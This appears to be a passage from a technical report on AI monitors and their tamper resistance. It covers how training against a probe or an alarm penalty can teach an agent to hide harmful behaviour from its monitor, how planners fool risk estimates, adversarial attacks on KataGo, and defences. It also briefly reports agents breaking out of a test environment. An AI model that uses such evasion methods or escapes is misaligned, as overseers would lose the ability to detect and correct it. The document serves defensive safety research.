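To find out how much better a monitor could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two others directly on the test levels. The one that received the game image triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and in none when it wasn't. The one that received the agent's activations triggered requests in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, apparently because it had learned to do so near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, which resembles Chung and colleagues' suggestion about the blue tile. But the monitor received activations from only one late layer, and earlier layers may still represent the coin. Fitting a probe for the coin's position at every layer would be a more direct test.

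### Failures that nobody notices

Operators soon notice a monitor that raises too many alarms. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 15%, an operator who used to see ten false alarms per 1,000 harmless requests sees 150. A monitor that has stopped working raises fewer alarms, which may look like good news. After the Mistral update that halved detection, the same operator would see about one false alarm in 2,000 requests. She could notice the drop if she also counted the requests. If the false positive rate is still 1%, the chance of no alarms in 299 independent harmless requests is only 5%, so a longer run without alarms is a reason to test the monitor.

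A program can detect errors in a world model when the agent acts on them, by comparing the predicted board with the real one. On the wet floor, the first push would reveal the error, which is early enough if that box stops somewhere harmless. The program can't detect errors about actions the agent never takes, including any that lead it to avoid a safer route.

A wrongly learned goal may cause no prediction errors until the agent reaches the wall and doesn't get the reward it expected. Even then, the operator finds out only if the system still measures reward after training. Before the agent reaches the wall, it may be confident, events may match its plan and its activations may look normal. Only a test that compares the agent's behaviour with the intended goal can reveal the problem, and the test has to include levels where the coin isn't at the end.

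## Can the agent, its training or an attacker silence the warning?

A wet floor or an updated network weakens a monitor by accident. Systematic pressure is worse, because it steers the agent towards the very episodes that the monitor misses. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a warning survives such pressure. To put a number on it, one can fix the false positive rate and define

T(B) = the lowest share of harmful episodes that the monitor still catches under any pressure costing B or less

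Suppose a monitor normally catches 80% of the Sokoban levels in which a box gets stuck, and an attacker with 100 hours of computing time reduces this to 30%. T(100) is then at most 30%, because a better attacker with the same budget might lower the catch rate further. Such experiments can prove that a monitor is weak but not that it is strong.

The pressure can come from three places:

- An outsider can change what the agent observes, or act in the same environment in a way that misleads it.
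- A training process can reward the agent when the monitor stays quiet.
- A planner can pick the plan that looks best, which is often one whose risk its own model underestimates.

Unlike an attack, which requires someone who intends harm, training or the agent's planning can silence a monitor even if everyone who built the system wants the monitor to work.

### Who writes the record

Every monitor reads a record of the agent's computation, and the agent's own networks produce more of some records than of others.

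| Record | What the networks determine | What fixed code or rules determine |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | all the numbers | nothing |
| AlphaZero's search tree | policy prior, value estimates | search rule, visit counts, predicted boards |
| MuZero's search tree | policy prior, value estimates, predicted rewards and states | search rule, visit counts |
| Thinker's search tree | the same, and which futures to simulate | the log of what the agent simulated |
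| A written plan or imagined video | everything | nothing |

MuZero's network can't edit the visit counts in its search tree, and training doesn't change the code that adds them up. The agent also chooses its move from those counts, so they accurately record its next move whatever the network has learned. But training can still keep a dangerous move out of the tree by lowering its prior probability. The predicted states are even less secure, because a network generates them. AlphaZero avoids this last problem by using an exact simulator.

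Thinker's learned policy selects which futures to simulate, so it could learn to leave a risky push out of its simulated moves and still make the push. When the plan is written text or an imagined video, the network produces the whole record.

Nothing in ordinary training makes a network's activations look safe, because the network computes them for its own later layers. The activations must also contain the information the network needs to choose its action, which limits how much it can hide. But a probe reads only one encoding of that information, and Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often changes the encoding.

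All of this assumes that the agent can't reach the log. A game-playing network can't, but a language-model agent that runs commands on a computer might be able to. OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, which is a good reason to keep the log on a machine that the agent can't write to.

### Training that rewards a quiet monitor

Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm:

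new reward = R − λ · alarm

Here alarm is 1 or 0. The developer hopes that the agent will give up the harmful behaviour, but changing what the monitor reads also raises the new reward. Suppose that crossing the blue tile in the experiment by Chung and colleagues is forbidden but saves the agent steps worth 0.1. With λ = 0.5, crossing the tile leaves the agent 0.4 worse off than walking round it if the alarm goes off, and 0.1 better off if it doesn't.

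*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that training a language model against a probe can make the probe miss much of what it used to detect. Similar training might distort the predicted states in MuZero's tree, although the search code would still record the chosen move correctly.

A monitor's score can also influence training in less obvious ways. If a developer trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms, that version may raise fewer partly because it hides harmful behavior better. Deleting every flagged episode from the training data still leaves the agent to learn from the harmful episodes that the monitor missed.

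A shield can also silence the warning if the log records the wrong action. Suppose the agent proposes "push left", the shield substitutes "wait", and the log pairs "push left" with the harmless board that followed. A world model trained on this log will learn that pushing left is harmless. The literature review *Towards Safe World Models* points out that such records attribute the outcome of one action to another. The remedy is to log both the proposed and the executed action, and to train the world model on the executed one.

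### The optimiser's curse

A planner can mislead a monitor with no training pressure and no attacker. Suppose a warehouse robot compares ten plans that are all equally good. Its estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no single estimate is biased. But the robot picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such errors is, on average,

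E[max(ε₁, ε₂, …, ε₁₀)] ≈ 1.54

The chosen plan therefore looks 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. With 100 plans, the figure rises to 2.51. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and a more thorough search makes it worse.

The same thing happens to an estimate of risk if the planner uses it to choose between plans. Suppose every plan would bring the robot within 5 cm of a shelf, so an alarm would always be correct. The robot's estimate of this gap has an error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The planner favors plans with wide estimated gaps, and the monitor raises an alarm if the estimated gap for the chosen plan is below 8 cm.

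| Plans compared | Average estimated gap of the chosen plan | Chance that the monitor stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 cm | 6.7% |
| 10 | 8.1 cm | 50% |
| 100 | 10.0 cm | 99.9% |

The threshold and the accuracy of the individual estimates are the same in all three rows. An engineer who tested this monitor on randomly chosen plans would conclude that it misses one dangerous plan in 15, but in use it would miss nearly all of them. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the general point that a model can be well calibrated on average but not on the plans that a planner selects.

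Real planners usually suffer less than this. The plans in a search tree share a network and many predicted states, so their errors are related and partly cancel when the planner compares them. Some plans are also truly better than others. If the true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors with a standard deviation of σ, the share of a plan's apparent lead over the average that comes from error is, on average,

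σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If σ and τ are equal, half of the lead is real. An engineer who knows both can correct for the rest by moving each estimate towards the average.

However, MuZero makes larger errors on rarely taken actions, so it is more likely to choose an unusual plan by mistake. The policy prior works against this, and He and colleagues describe it as an indirect way of accounting for the model's uncertainty. Other planners penalize plans the model is uncertain about. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, the benefit depends on whether the uncertainty estimate captures the errors that affect the decision.

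A better remedy for a monitor is to score the chosen plan again with a second model that had no part in choosing it. If the second model is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, its estimate for the chosen plan is unbiased, and the chance of a missed alarm in the example drops back to 6.7%. With ten plans and a correlation of ρ between the two models' errors, the second estimate is still too optimistic by an average of ρ × 1.54 standard deviations, or about 1.5 cm when ρ is 0.5.

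This protection also weakens if the planner can keep submitting plans until one passes. If it submits ten plans that each still leave a 5 cm gap, the chance that at least one passes is again 50%. An engineer should therefore limit the number of attempts per decision, or call in a person after the second or third rejection.

### Confident and losing at Go

The best evidence on how search-based agents behave under attack comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo works much like AlphaZero, with a policy prior, a value network and a tree search that uses the true rules. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and in the games they could only place stones or pass.

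Their best adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than any human. Human amateurs can beat this adversary, but it wins against KataGo by exploiting the program's tendency to badly misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring.

KataGo's value estimate gave almost no useful warning. For most of a typical lost game, the estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%. It then collapsed, often only one move before KataGo lost the ring. In a sample of 25 lost games in which KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, the last chance to save the game came on average 8.4 moves before the capture. An alarm triggered by a collapse one move before the capture would therefore come about seven moves too late.

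The adversary was trained only to win, not to keep KataGo's estimate high. The estimate stayed high anyway because the misjudgement that lost KataGo the game was the same one a monitor would have read. An attacker who also wanted to keep the alarm quiet would not have needed to do anything else.

The predicted boards didn't cause the failure either, since KataGo's search applies the exact rules. A program that checked the preferred rollout for the loss of a large group would have assessed every board correctly. But it could have raised an alarm only once that rollout reached the capture, and the prior and the value network probably directed the search away from the capture until shortly before the end.

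More search made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo had a million simulations per move and to 72% when it had 10 million, with 50 games at each setting. But ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took ten positions from games against an earlier adversary in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. The stronger adversary had learned to set traps that take more moves to complete. In five positions from games that this adversary had won against KataGo with a million simulations, KataGo still chose a losing move every time when given a billion.

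KataGo's activations may have contained a sign of trouble that its value estimate lacked. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The change made almost no difference to the game, but at one layer a few of the 256 channels changed clearly across the whole board. A probe on those channels might have warned that KataGo was in a kind of position it misjudges. However, the channels also reacted, more weakly, to a ring that was in no danger, so the probe would have raised some false alarms. The researchers examined only a few pairs, and they did not train an adversary to win without disturbing these channels. A probe would have to withstand such an adversary before anyone could call it more tamper-resistant than the value estimate.

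Go may also be a special case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. An attacker playing Go chooses every second move, and few warehouse robots face an opponent with that much control.

### Defences against known and new attacks

An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo's network by getting it to pass too soon, which ends the game. Over 250 games, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. After a hand-written rule against passing early was added, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the defended program and found the weakness with rings. Like a shield, the rule guaranteed that the program would avoid one mistake but had no effect on others.

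KataGo's developer responded to the second attack by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell close to zero. After further training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 simulations per move. That training took about 1,155 days on one graphics processor, in addition to the 2,223 days for the original adversary.

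*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly: training on hand-made examples of the attack, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. All three were vulnerable to newly trained adversaries. The table combines the paper's results for the first two defences with those of Wang and colleagues for the undefended program. The last column gives the computing time used to train the adversary as a share of that used to train its target.

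| Defence | Simulations per move | Games lost to a new adversary | Adversary's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| Hand-made examples | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The last two rows show how testing a monitor against only a weak adversary can be misleading. A test at 4,096 simulations against only the adversary with the smaller budget would have made the program look nearly safe. An adversary with a larger budget beat the same program in 42% of games, even though the program searched 16 times as much.

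The program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, lost 78% of games at 65,536 simulations per move. Since the architecture made little difference, Tseng and colleagues suspect the weakness comes from training a program only against itself.

They also found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less computing than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. An engineer could probably refit a probe to catch a known way of evading it with little computing, but she shouldn't expect it to catch the next one. Defences did increase the computing needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this sort, attacking KataGo might take too much computing to attempt.

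### Designing a monitor to withstand pressure

The simplest measure is to keep the monitor's score out of training, which includes the less obvious step of not using it to choose between versions of the agent or to filter data. The little direct evidence for this measure comes from probes on language models. It also prevents developers from using their best detector of bad behaviour to correct that behaviour. A compromise is to train with one monitor and keep another, which uses a different record, only for checking.

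A separate world model or evaluator has more support, both from the arithmetic of the optimiser's curse and from the Go experiments. In the games that ended with an early pass, the adversary's value network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the true figure was 98.8%. A neural network could therefore judge these positions correctly, even though KataGo's did not. But the adversary's network had trained on such games, and an evaluator whose developers did not know about the attack might have been as wrong as KataGo's.

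Training two models separately doesn't by itself make their errors independent. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are far below its 97% against KataGo, which suggests that the programs' errors overlap only partly. They probably understate the overlap, because the adversary still planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. A human expert who had studied the adversary's games used the same strategy to beat Leela Zero when it was running 100,000 simulations per move.

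Like a fallback controller, the evaluator should have its own sensors where possible, as *Towards Safe World Models* also recommends. This is especially important for robots that plan by generating a video of the future, because an attacker can change such a robot's action while the video stays nearly the same, according to the review. A monitor that checked only the video would then be checking a plan that the robot isn't following. A separate model that predicts the result from the proposed action and another sensor's reading is more likely to detect the change.

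The latest round of training cannot change an old copy of the world model, but the copy becomes less accurate as the agent changes, so it needs updates of its own. He and colleagues used MuZero's world model from different stages of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from various stages, and found that the errors were smallest when the two stages matched. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating later policies.

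Recalibration after an update is necessary even without an attacker, as Shire and Kim's results with frozen probes showed, but it also gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the threshold. If an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score from 59 safe episodes, a single harmful episode planted among them can raise it enough to silence the monitor. With 93 episodes, the engineer can use the second-highest score and still have 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5%. One planted episode then can't push the threshold above the highest genuine score, but two can, so the engineer should still check where the episodes came from.

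If an attacker has corrupted the training data, restoring an old version of the world model may not be enough. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a policy trained on a corrupted model's predictions keeps what it learned even after engineers replace the model. Engineers therefore have to trace everything that learned from the bad data. The review found little direct evidence on how to automatically recertify a world-model system that keeps changing.

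Developers should also report a monitor's performance against a stated attacker budget. Tseng and colleagues give the adversary's computing time as a share of the defended program's, which makes their defences easy to compare. But computing time isn't enough by itself. Limits on changes to an image, the number of queries and the share of poisoned training data restrict different resources, so, as the same review points out, one can't rank attacks across them. A useful report would state what the attacker could see and change, how much computing the attack used, and whether the attacker knew about the monitor and could adapt to it.

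None of these studies tests a probe and a plan readout on the same agent under equal pressure. The Go experiments attacked the agent's play, and *RL-Obfuscation* covers only monitors that read activations. An engineer could run this test on MuZero in Sokoban, using the probe, rollout check and false positive rate from the proposed comparison of detection times. She would train one copy of the agent with a penalty for the probe's alarms and another with the same penalty for the rollout check's alarms, for the same number of steps. She would also have to count the stuck boxes on the real board, because fewer alarms could mean either that the agent had learned to hide its mistakes or that it had stopped making them.
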